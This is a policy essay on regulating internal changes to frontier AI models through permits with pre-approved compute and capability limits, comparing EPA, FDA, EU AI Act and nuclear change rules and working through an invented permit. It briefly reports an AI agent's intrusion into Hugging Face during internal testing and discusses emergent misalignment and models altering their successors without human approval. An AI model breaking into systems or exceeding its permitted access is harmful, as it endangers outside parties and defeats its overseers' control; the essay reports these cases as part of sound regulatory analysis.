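# Verifying internal changes to AI systems under a permit with pre-approved compute or capability limits

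## What a permit with pre-approved limits is

An envelope permit lets its holder make many changes without asking each time, as long as they all stay within a set of limits, the envelope, that the regulator approved beforehand. Regulators of air pollution and medical devices already issue approvals of this general kind. For AI, a regulator and a developer would agree on how much computing may go into a model and how capable the model may become. The developer could then retrain, modify and use its systems as it liked until it reached one of those limits. No government appears to have issued such a permit for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

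A permit with pre-approved limits matters most for internal changes, which are changes the developer makes to a model, its tools or its use inside the company, before a public release or without one. Customers and rivals notice a release, but an internal change may leave no trace outside the company's computers. The value of a limit on internal changes therefore depends largely on how well the regulator can check it.

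### What developers change, and in what units

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. In the first stage, the developer trains the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in huge amounts of text. Further rounds, called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions, solve problems or operate software. A developer can repeat post-training on the same model as often as it likes, and many internal changes are rounds of post-training. Inference means running the trained model to get answers or have it do work. Internal deployment means a company running its own model for its own purposes, such as writing code or doing research.

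The usual unit for measuring training is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. Computing speed, measured in operations per second, has nearly the same abbreviation, and even specialists confuse the two. For example, *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, defines FLOPs as operations per second. A permit that used this definition would limit how fast the chips run but not the size of the model.

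Regulators could also count chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Most large fleets mix several generations of chip, so analysts convert the hours to their equivalent on a common chip, often Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. Counting chip-hours requires only a record of which chips ran and when, but regulators cannot tell from the count what the chips computed.

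Neither unit measures what a model can do, so developers and governments use capability tests, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In a cyber test, the model might have to find a flaw in a practice network and use it to break in.

### Approving each change, none, or a whole range

The strictest alternative to an envelope permit is approval of each change. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for US frontier AI regulation, defines approval regulation as barring a firm from marketing a product, or in some cases even developing it, until a regulator has explicitly approved it based on safety experiments. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates new drugs this way, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does new types of aircraft. But AI models change faster than aircraft types. If every retraining needed a 30-day review and a company could file only one application at a time,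 it could make about twelve changes a year.

At the other extreme, the developer can change what it likes without prior approval, and the government steps in afterwards if it learns of a problem. The United States is close to this today. Sanger (2026) points out in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals to build a data centre than to build the models it will help to produce.

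Under an envelope permit, the regulator reviews only at the start. It does not ask for the developer's actual plans, so it has to judge the worst case the limits allow, which is the largest model, trained by the best available methods and put to the riskiest permitted use. This is harder than judging whether one particular update is safe, but the regulator does it only once per permit. The permit also sets a hard limit on where many small updates can lead, which matters because twenty modest updates, each harmless compared with the one before, can add up to a very different model.

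An envelope permit lets the developer move faster and keep more of its plans private. Under *Certified Safe*, a firm would need a "Training Authorization" before it trained a large model, and the application would include details of the model, a timeline and estimates of how its capabilities will grow. These details would be valuable to competitors, so *Certified Safe* recommends strict information and personnel security at the regulator. An envelope permit would require the developer to write down much less of this information in advance.

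The drawback is that the developer no longer has to ask the regulator to approve each change, which gave it a reason to show its evidence. Under an envelope permit, the regulator hears nothing between reports, whether a company is complying or cheating. Approval of each change requires detection too, and *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, such as internal deployment, first among the five major challenges for its own scheme. But under that scheme the regulator only has to discover that an unapproved change happened. Under an envelope permit most changes are legal, so the regulator also has to measure how large they were.

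### An invented permit

A made-up example makes the trade concrete. Suppose a developer owns chips with the combined power of 500,000 H100s. Its permit, which is invented and resembles nothing now in force, runs for one year and allows any internal change on three conditions:

(a) no model, counted together with its successors, exceeds 5 × 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training;

(b) capabilities R&D, meaning the research and training that makes AI systems more capable, takes at most 20% of each month's chip-hours;

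(c) no model passes a named cyber test, whose pass mark the regulator fixed in advance.

If the developer uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the first training of a new model and 0.6 × 10^26 for post-training, it has 1.4 × 10^26 left for all later versions derived from that model. It can use this for one big update or a hundred small ones. It can also connect the model to internal databases or give it more of the company's routine coding, since no condition in the permit restricts tools or ordinary use. But if it has the model run AI experiments, those chip-hours count towards the 20%, because they serve capabilities R&D even though they are inference.

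In a 30-day month the fleet supplies 500,000 × 720 = 360 million chip-hours, and capabilities R&D may use 72 million of them. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. If a large run achieves 40% of that, one chip-hour yields 4 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, and training a model at the ceiling of condition (a) takes about 347 million chip-hours. That is 4.8 months of the R&D allowance with no other research running, or 29 days on the whole fleet.

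Condition (a) limits how large a model can get, and condition (b) limits how soon it can reach that size. A developer that secretly switched its entire fleet to training could reach the ceiling in a month, and neither its number of chips nor its total chip-hours would reveal the switch. Condition (c) covers better training methods, which can produce a more dangerous model with the same FLOP.

The closest published proposal is probably in Christoph's World Economic Forum essay, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs over a period, and developers would obtain tradable permits denominated in compute. Independent evaluations would help set a risk multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, for example, a run of 10^26 FLOP would use up permits for 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a developer with better safeguards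 would need fewer permits for the same run. Enforcement would rely on random audits and escalating penalties. This scheme limits training runs across an industry, whereas the invented permit limits one company and also covers what it does with models it has already trained.

Christoph's main argument is that compute is easy to count. Cloud providers already log and bill it by the hour, and he compares counting it to measuring carbon at the smokestack. The argument seems fair for a limit on total computing. It is much less convincing for a limit like condition (b), because a bill shows that a chip ran for an hour but not whether it was serving a customer or running an experiment. Christoph concedes that compute is not itself harm and that developers might split up their workloads to stay under a threshold.

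### The licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024

Licensing had more support a few years ago than it has now. In 2023, according to CSIS, OpenAI openly called for licences for powerful models. That same year, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, who came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made the case for regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and that models spread fast. They wanted safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what was going on, and a way to enforce compliance. One option for enforcement was to require a licence for deployment, and potentially for development, though they warned about overregulation in the same passage.

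They also wrote that their own definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for regulatory use. They suggested a very large amount of training compute as a first filter, but added that good data and new algorithms can also produce state-of-the-art performance. Anyone drafting an envelope permit today faces the same problem of definition.

A year later, *Certified Safe* set out the procedure in detail, using the FAA's certification of aircraft types as a template. The procedure would apply to any model whose planned training exceeded a large compute threshold. After the Training Authorization, during monitored training, the regulator and the applicant would draw up a list of requirements, and the applicant would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. The applicant would run those experiments after training. If the results showed that the model met the requirements, the regulator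 would issue a deployment card stating the conditions of legal use. Each authorisation covers a single model, so a developer would have to repeat the process for each large model it planned.

Legislators chose lighter measures. California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, a demanding safety bill, in September 2024. He signed its milder successor, S.B. 53, a year later, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Both laws make developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. CSIS compared nine such laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found four common elements, none of which is prior approval: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

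### Executive Order 14409 and the dispute over a de facto licence

In 2026, cybersecurity brought prior approval back into debate. Some officials had publicly likened the administration's plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. On 2 June, President Trump signed a milder order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409. It calls for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide what counts as a "covered frontier model". It also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing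 in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

That disclaimer prevents officials from reading section 3 as a power to license, but it does not affect their powers under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers to apply export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and directed the company to bar foreign nationals from both. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy) recounts that Anthropic could not reliably comply and withdrew the models. On 26 June OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the administration had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. The same day the government let Anthropic restore Mythos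 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls this the functional equivalent of licensing, without a statute and in near-total secrecy. It objects mostly to the process. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Reddy explains how a voluntary scheme can become compulsory in practice. The government helps to choose who gets early access, so taking part becomes a competitive advantage, and because the benchmark is classified, a developer can only learn whether its model is covered by coming forward. He says a laboratory could instead decline and the framework could become irrelevant, but he thinks this unlikely after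 what happened in June. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, similarly describes a "soft compliance" system in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

The critics have the stronger argument about releases. Two leading companies changed their launches in a single month because the government wanted them to. The administration finalised its framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, so outsiders cannot tell what would happen to a company that refused. But a de facto licence to release a model is quite different from a licence to train or modify one. The June interventions concerned access to finished models, and the 30-day window is tied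 to a planned release, so it does not apply to a developer that keeps a model in-house.

### The position in December 2026

Congress had passed no licensing law by the start of December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won Congress in November and that several bills were still being revised. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan law but considers its scope and timing uncertain while the other party holds the White House. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September is voluntary, and the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it does not create a government certification.

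Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is the proposal closest to a licence. *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would need reapproval every ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. The proposal is an outline and has not been introduced as a bill, and it does not define "AI company".

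Most of the other proposals concern stopping a model. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a draft with a general blocking power. Anthropic's own draft is much narrower. To halt a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge and show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains.

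The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, but it covers only systems that a company offers to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. This leaves a gap, because the breach that prompted the bill, an OpenAI agent's intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face, began in an internal test with an unreleased model (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). A planned revision of another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would address internal changes more directly. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico, it would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

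## How existing law approves changes in advance

US rules for factories, medical devices and nuclear power plants already include forms of envelope permit, and the EU's AI Act has a version for some AI systems. Under all four, an operator that wants to make an important change must normally get approval or repeat an assessment, but changes within certain limits are exempt. Those limits range from tons of pollution to the operator's own judgement of risk, and some are much easier to check than others.

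### A cap on a factory's pollution

The owner of a large US factory may need an air permit before altering its equipment. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality* sets the usual test. An alteration is a "major modification", and needs a permit before construction starts, if it raises emissions of a pollutant by a significant amount. That amount is 40 tons a year for nitrogen oxides and 0.6 tons a year for lead. The increase must be significant both for the project alone and after the owner counts other recent increases and decreases at the plant.

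A plantwide applicability limit, or PAL, replaces this test with one annual cap on a single pollutant from the whole plant. PALs are optional, according to EPA's *Guidance on Plantwide Applicability Limitation Provisions Under the New Source Review Regulations* (2020). As long as total emissions stay below the cap, the owner can add furnaces, change fuels or rearrange production without any of these changes counting as a major modification for that pollutant. Other emission standards still apply.

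The regulator bases the cap on past emissions. The owner chooses any 24 consecutive months from the previous ten years (five for power plants), and the baseline is the average annual emissions in that period, excluding anything emitted in breach of the law. The regulator adds the amount that the rules define as significant for the pollutant. It also subtracts the emissions of any unit permanently closed since that period and adds the most that any unit built since then could emit. The public has at least 30 days to comment, and the cap lasts ten years.

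An imaginary factory has three furnaces that emitted 250, 120 and 30 tons of nitrogen oxides a year in the chosen period, or 400 tons in all. Adding the significant amount of 40 tons gives 440. If the smallest furnace has since closed, its 30 tons are subtracted and the cap is 410. The owner then cuts the largest furnace's emissions by 60 tons and builds a new furnace that emits 80. The yearly total is 250 − 60 + 120 + 80 = 390 tons, so the new furnace needs no approval under this programme. The new furnace's 80 tons are twice the significant amount, so without the cap the owner would have to show that the 60-ton cut could be counted against them. The cut could be counted only if it was itself enforceable.

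At the end of each month, the owner adds up the plant's emissions over the last 12 months. Suppose the total through March is 396 tons, including 30 tons from April of last year. If the plant emits 41 tons this April, the new total is 396 − 30 + 41 = 407 tons, just under the cap. During the permit's first 11 months, the owner counts only emissions since the permit began but compares them with the full annual cap, so a plant could use most of its first year's allowance in a few months.

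The regulator has to approve how the owner measures all this, and there are four standard methods:

- continuous monitors that sample and record emissions at least every 15 minutes;
- instruments that track something related to emissions, such as gas flow or the voltage in a pollution filter;
- calculations from the content of the coatings and solvents that the plant uses;
- emission factors, which are typical rates of pollution for a given amount of activity.

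Startups, shutdowns and malfunctions count towards the total. The data must be good enough for a court to admit as evidence against the owner, who must revalidate the underlying data at least every five years. Every six months, the owner sends the regulator its totals, all the data behind them, a list of units it has added or modified, and a signed statement that the report is true and complete. The owner must also report any breach promptly.

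For any period without monitoring, the owner must report the most the unit could have emitted, ignoring legal limits on how the unit runs, unless the permit specifies another method. Say the new furnace emitted 7 tons in April but could have emitted 15 at full capacity. If its monitor was broken all month, the owner has to report 15, which raises the plant's 12-month total from 407 to 415 tons and puts it over its cap.

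A PAL becomes invalid if the owner does not use a monitoring system that meets the rules. States that run their own version of the programme can keep this condition, and the Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Monitoring Requirements* repeat it almost word for word. The cap must also be "enforceable as a practical matter". Two court cases dealt in part with record-keeping under the air rules. New York v. EPA addressed it for plants that change equipment without a permit because they expect no significant increase in emissions, and Texas v. EPA addressed it for flexible permits.

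The regulator must reopen a PAL to correct errors in the original calculation, and may lower it to meet new federal requirements or protect local air quality. To raise it, the owner needs a full permit for the units causing the increase, however small it is. The owner must also show that the plant would exceed the current cap even with modern pollution controls on its larger existing units. If the owner lets the PAL expire, the regulator divides the cap among the individual units, and the ordinary test applies again to future changes.

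Commenting on the EPA's 2020 guidance, the law firm Seyfarth noted that relatively few factories had adopted plantwide applicability limits (PALs) in the 17 years since they began. The EPA blamed confusion over its earlier guidance. According to Seyfarth, industry finds the process formidable, particularly because state agencies have little or no experience with PALs and are reluctant to grant them.

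### Named changes to medical devices

The safety of a medical device has no unit like the ton, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves particular changes instead. A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission before it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. These submissions add up. Carvalho (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, counts 53,315 supplements for 1,678 devices on the FDA's premarket approval route, which is about 32 per device. (The article prints the average as 3177, evidently because of a lost decimal point.)

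Under a predetermined change control plan, a device manufacturer describes future changes in its application and can later make them without applying again. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan for an AI-enabled device into three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the performance they should achieve. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, with pass marks fixed in advance. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

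For software that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays, the description might allow retraining on images from more hospitals so that the software misses fewer cases. The protocol would specify how to collect and label the images, how to retrain the model, and what score it must reach on test images not used in training. The impact assessment might consider whether the new version could improve on average but get worse for children.

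The FDA considers a change consistent with the plan only if the description includes it and the manufacturer follows the protocol. In the X-ray example, retraining on ultrasound images would not be consistent because the plan does not mention them. Neither would retraining on the planned X-rays without running the test, even if the new version were better. In either case, the manufacturer would probably need a new submission before making the change. A device that deviates from its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, so the FDA can seek to seize it or ask a court for an injunction. There is no penalty for not making a planned change.

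The manufacturer reports much less to the regulator along the way than a factory under a PAL does. It records each change in its own quality system, the procedures and files it uses to control design and production. The FDA recommends that the device's labelling describe changes as the manufacturer makes them, and can require notice if a device does not work as intended under the plan. The FDA therefore relies heavily on the manufacturer's records. For devices that need premarket approval, it must refuse a plan if it finds that the company's manufacturing methods or controls violate the quality rules.

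A plan must also stay within the device's original purpose. Regulators from the UK, the US and Canada agreed in 2023 that plans should be "focused and bounded". The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that such plans can include ways to detect a failed change and reverse it. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum also adopted the requirement to stay within the original purpose in August 2026 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). The forum expects that changing the plan itself will usually require a new authorisation.

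Another FDA rule guards against gradual drift from one product to the next. Many manufacturers get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that the FDA reviewed, not one updated under the plan.

The FDA first issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans on 4 December 2024, following a draft in April 2023. FDA's *FY 2025 Real Time Report* confirms the December date, and the agency presented the document in a January webinar called FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is a second final version with the same three parts. Secondary sources disagree about when the guidance became final. The National Law Review calls the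 December document "initial guidance" and dates the final version to 18 August 2025.

Uptake has been low here as well. According to Carvalho, the FDA had approved 1,016 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2024, and 15 of them, about 1.5%, had a change plan. This share is weak evidence of whether manufacturers like the scheme, because the total includes devices approved long before the 2022 law and the first final guidance appeared in the last month of the count. With so few plans, there is not yet much experience of how they work over several rounds of changes.

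### Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk AI systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning after they go into use. Changes to these systems or their performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

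Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Carvalho's complaint that the Act does not clearly define the term is therefore a little unfair, but the definition leaves open how specific the plan has to be. "The system will adapt to new customer data" could describe almost any change, whereas an FDA plan has to specify the methods and pass marks. Under Article 96, the European Commission is to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle how specific a plan must be.

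The EU AI Act requires providers to monitor their systems after release and report serious problems, so a bad change may be detected through its effects. But for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. In those cases, a provider can draw up its own list of permitted changes without outside approval.

Article 43(4) will have no practical effect until the duties for high-risk systems begin. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 43(4) is also separate from the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which are aimed at frontier developers.

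### The operator's judgement in nuclear plants

A US nuclear plant operates under a licence and a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses possible accidents. Under 10 CFR 50.59, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised it in 1999, the operator can change the plant or its procedures, or run tests that the report does not describe, without a licence amendment. The change or test must not require changing the technical specifications, which are the binding operating limits in the licence, and must pass eight further criteria.

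Four of these criteria rule out anything more than a "minimal" increase in the frequency of accidents, in the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions, or in the consequences of either. Two more rule out changes that could cause a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result from any in the report. The operator must not exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel. It also must not depart from the report's methods of safety analysis. If a change fails any criterion, the operator needs an amendment before making it.

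For example, an operator might want to replace the electrical controls of two cooling pumps with digital ones. The new controls could well be more reliable, but if both run the same software, one bug might stop both pumps at once. If the safety report only considered the loss of one pump, the operator would have to apply for an amendment. The operator's engineers have to foresee this risk themselves, because no instrument can detect it.

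The NRC monitors these changes mainly through paperwork and inspection. The operator must write down why each change needs no amendment, keep the records, and send the NRC brief descriptions of its changes, with summaries of the evaluations, at least every 24 months. The permission lasts as long as the licence. Wrongly judging that a change needs no amendment is a violation, but the plant may run with the change for up to two years before the NRC hears about it.

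This approach can miss the combined effect of many small changes. Operators update the safety report as the plant changes and judge each new change against the updated version, so ten minimal increases could add up to one that is more than minimal.

### Which limits a regulator can check

| Scheme | What the limit applies to | Who decides whether a change fits | How the regulator finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
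| Plantwide limit | Tons of one pollutant | The owner, using approved measurements | Reports every six months, plus prompt reports of breaches |
| FDA change plan | Changes named in the plan | The manufacturer, using tests fixed in advance | The manufacturer's records and labelling |
| Article 43(4) | Changes named in the technical documentation | The provider | The documentation, and reports of serious problems |
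| 10 CFR 50.59 | Changes that pass eight safety criteria | The plant operator | Summaries at least every 24 months, plus inspections |

The plantwide limit is the easiest to enforce. If emissions total 415 tons and the cap is 410, the owner has violated the permit, whatever the reason. Under an FDA plan, an inspector has to compare what the manufacturer did with what it promised, which takes more expertise but leaves fairly little to dispute if the plan is precise. Enforcement under Article 43(4) depends on how precisely the provider wrote its own documentation. The nuclear rule is the hardest to enforce, because the NRC has to show that the operator's engineers misjudged a risk, and competent engineers can disagree about what counts as minimal.

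The schemes fall in a different order when ranked by how much freedom they give. The plantwide limit and the nuclear rule cover changes that nobody had thought of when the regulator approved the permit, but FDA plans and Article 43(4) do not. This would matter a lot to an AI developer, since its researchers cannot list the training methods they will use in a year. The invented permit therefore follows the plantwide approach, with limits on FLOP, R&D chip-hours and cyber-test results.

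### What an AI permit could copy

The rule on missing data would transfer well. Suppose 5% of the chips under the invented permit, or 25,000 chips, produced no usable logs for a 30-day month. The regulator would count their 25,000 × 720 = 18 million chip-hours as capabilities R&D, which is a quarter of the monthly allowance of 72 million. If the developer had already logged 60 million chip-hours of R&D, its total of 78 million would breach the permit. The developer would have a strong reason to keep its logs working, and the regulator would not have to prove what the unlogged chips had been doing. However, the rule only helps with chips that the regulator knows about.

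An AI permit could also become invalid if the developer stopped using the approved monitoring, but this would only be a deterrent if losing the permit left the developer under stricter rules. A factory that loses its PAL has to ask for permits again, and a device manufacturer without a change plan has to make submissions. A US frontier developer that lost its envelope permit today would go back to changing its models without prior approval, so it would have little reason to accept the permit. Legislators would have to require prior approval before they could offer relief from it. Even then, developers might not apply, since few factories and device makers have used the schemes that offer them such relief.

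A regulator could borrow the FDA's modification protocol. It could require the same tests after every major round of training, with methods and pass marks that the developer cannot adjust afterwards, though it could not expect a full list of changes to a general-purpose model. It could also require each new version to be compared with both the previous version and the one it originally reviewed, which would catch the slow drift that the nuclear rule allows. The nuclear rule's written evaluation would also be useful for changes that cannot be measured numerically, such as giving a model access to new internal systems. But AI has no equivalent of the nuclear safety report, with its agreed list of accidents, so a developer's claim that a change adds only "minimal" risk would be hard to test.

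Other parts of the plantwide rule would work badly for AI. A cap based on past use would favour whichever company had used the most compute, and it could block the next model if that model needed several times more than the last. The renewal rule would encourage waste. If a factory's recent emissions plus the significant amount reach at least 80% of the cap, the regulator can renew the cap at the same level without further analysis. A plant well below that may get a lower cap, although the regulator can choose to reward voluntary cuts. A developer under the same rule might run pointless experiments to protect its allowance. A ten-year term would also be too long for a technology that changes this fast.

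If the regulator checked only the 12-month total, the developer could use its whole fleet for training in the first month, finish a model at the invented permit's FLOP ceiling in 29 days and still comply. The model would take about 347 million chip-hours, or 40% of the 864 million that twelve monthly allowances of 72 million add up to. An annual total suits pollution better, at least where the damage depends on how much a plant emits over the year and not on when.

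The biggest difference between a factory's emissions cap and a compute cap is what each one measures. A ton of nitrogen oxides is itself the harm, or very close to it, and it does much the same damage whichever furnace it comes from, so the regulator can let the owner decide what goes on inside the factory. Computing isn't harmful in itself, and the same amount could train a weather model or one that breaks into networks. The 20% limit on capabilities R&D is even less like an emissions cap, because it depends on the purpose of the work. The cyber test comes closer to measuring the harm, but nobody can run it every 15 minutes, the way a stack monitor takes readings.

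The air rules allow indirect measurement, such as tracking gas flow instead of pollution, if the owner has current data from its own site showing that the two are related across the full range of operation. Where the owner cannot show this, the regulator must either assume the highest emissions it can reasonably estimate or treat running the unit in that range as a violation. If an AI regulator applied the same test, training compute would probably fail as a measure of capability, since each new training method changes the relationship between the two. A regulator that still wanted to use compute would have to check it against capability tests far more often than every five years.

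## Which internal changes matter, and which the present rules catch

A regulator that limits internal changes has to decide which ones it needs to know about. Developers can change their systems every day, and most changes are harmless. The regulator would want to know how much training compute a change uses, and how much it alters what the system can do or the damage the system could cause. Compute is much easier to measure than those effects, so lawmakers have mostly based their numerical thresholds on it, but a change that uses very little compute can still be dangerous.

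### The main kinds of internal change

A new pretraining run, the first stage of training, normally uses far more compute than any other change. Post-training, which follows it, takes several forms. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller set of examples, such as its own program code. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs, so similar abilities take less compute to run.

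Other changes can leave the weights unchanged. A developer can connect the model to new tools, let it work longer on each task, or switch off a filter that blocks harmful requests. The developer can also give more of its staff access to the model, or hand research to AI agents, which are models that carry out long series of steps by themselves.

| Change | Training compute | What it can alter |
|---|---|---|
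| New pretraining | Very large | Ability at almost every task |
| Reinforcement learning | Small to large | Skill at tasks with a clear score, such as coding, and general behaviour |
| Fine-tuning | Usually small | Knowledge of one field, and willingness to refuse requests |
| Distillation | Small to large | The cost of an ability, and so how many copies the company can run |
| New tools or longer running time | None | What the model can reach, and how long a task it can finish |
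| Removing safeguards | None or small | Whether the model helps with harmful requests |
| Wider internal deployment | None | How many people and systems an error can affect |
| Handing research to AI agents | None directly | How fast later changes come, and how closely people check them |

Research agents and longer running times can use a great deal of inference, but a count of training FLOP leaves it out.

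In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg rank the ways a business can customise a model from least to most extensive, starting with better prompts and ending with distillation. This ranking is a poor guide to risk. Retrieval, in which the model looks up documents while it answers, is near the low end and involves no training. Hacker and Holweg think retrieval from an ordinary company archive typically adds no significant risk, but retrieval from the files of a nuclear oversight agency probably would.

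### Small changes with large effects

Even minimal fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model's behaviour changes significantly and unexpectedly. Hacker and Holweg therefore argue that a small dataset doesn't guarantee that a modification is minor. They expect well-curated industrial data to cause few problems, and they don't claim that most fine-tuning is dangerous.

Suppose the holder of the invented permit has an unreleased model trained with 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. In February, the holder fine-tunes the model on the company's code using 10^22 FLOP, lets it start training runs without a person's approval, and switches off its refusals for 300 researchers. The fine-tuning uses 0.002% of the permit's FLOP ceiling and would take the whole fleet about 50 seconds. The other two changes use no training compute. But by the end of the month, the model can work better with the company's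 systems, can begin to alter its successors, and will help those researchers with requests it used to refuse.

Real developers make changes like these. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that frontier companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request. Companies can also give internal systems write access to experimental code and the ability to launch training runs, which a chatbot for outside customers would not have.

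A model can also be trained with a lot of compute without being general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, but list exceptions. A model trained with ten times that amount only to transcribe speech or play chess does not qualify, because it can do only one narrow kind of task.

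### Rules that count compute

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, which is normally the company that developed it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Even then, the modifying company only has to document its own changes and any new training data. The Commission set the threshold high so that most businesses could adapt models without taking on a provider's duties.

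For the invented model, one-third of the original compute is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. An outside company that carried out the February fine-tuning would use about one 12,000th of that. If the company did not know the original compute and could not estimate it, a fallback threshold would apply. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives this as one-third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk (the Act's term for risks specific to the most advanced models) and one-third of 10^23 FLOP for others. The company's threshold for modifying the invented model would then be about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 36 times lower than if it knew the original compute.

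That lack of information may be common. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), who work in legal compliance, warn in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that modifiers may struggle to estimate the compute without the original developer's help. They also object that the threshold can miss changes that use little compute but have large effects, and report that the EU's AI Office acknowledged these limitations. The Commission treats the one-third figure as only an indication. The underlying test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

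The guidelines also do not specify whether a modifier has to add up successive changes, according to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Three rounds of 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP on the invented model would total 1.5 × 10^26, which is over the threshold, but each round alone is well under it. Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total in case successive changes are counted together.

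Hacker and Holweg would keep a compute threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured check of what could go wrong after a change. A company would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan found major new risks. This would catch the nuclear files, but it depends on the company's engineers foreseeing the problem, much as the US nuclear rule does. The one-third rule seems reasonable for sorting thousands of business customers, most of whom do nothing dangerous, but it is close to useless for finding risky changes.

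It also does not apply to a frontier developer's changes to its own model. Under the Commission's guidelines, everything the developer does after the large pretraining run is part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) summarises the result as "never a new model". The developer must still keep its documentation and risk assessment up to date throughout.

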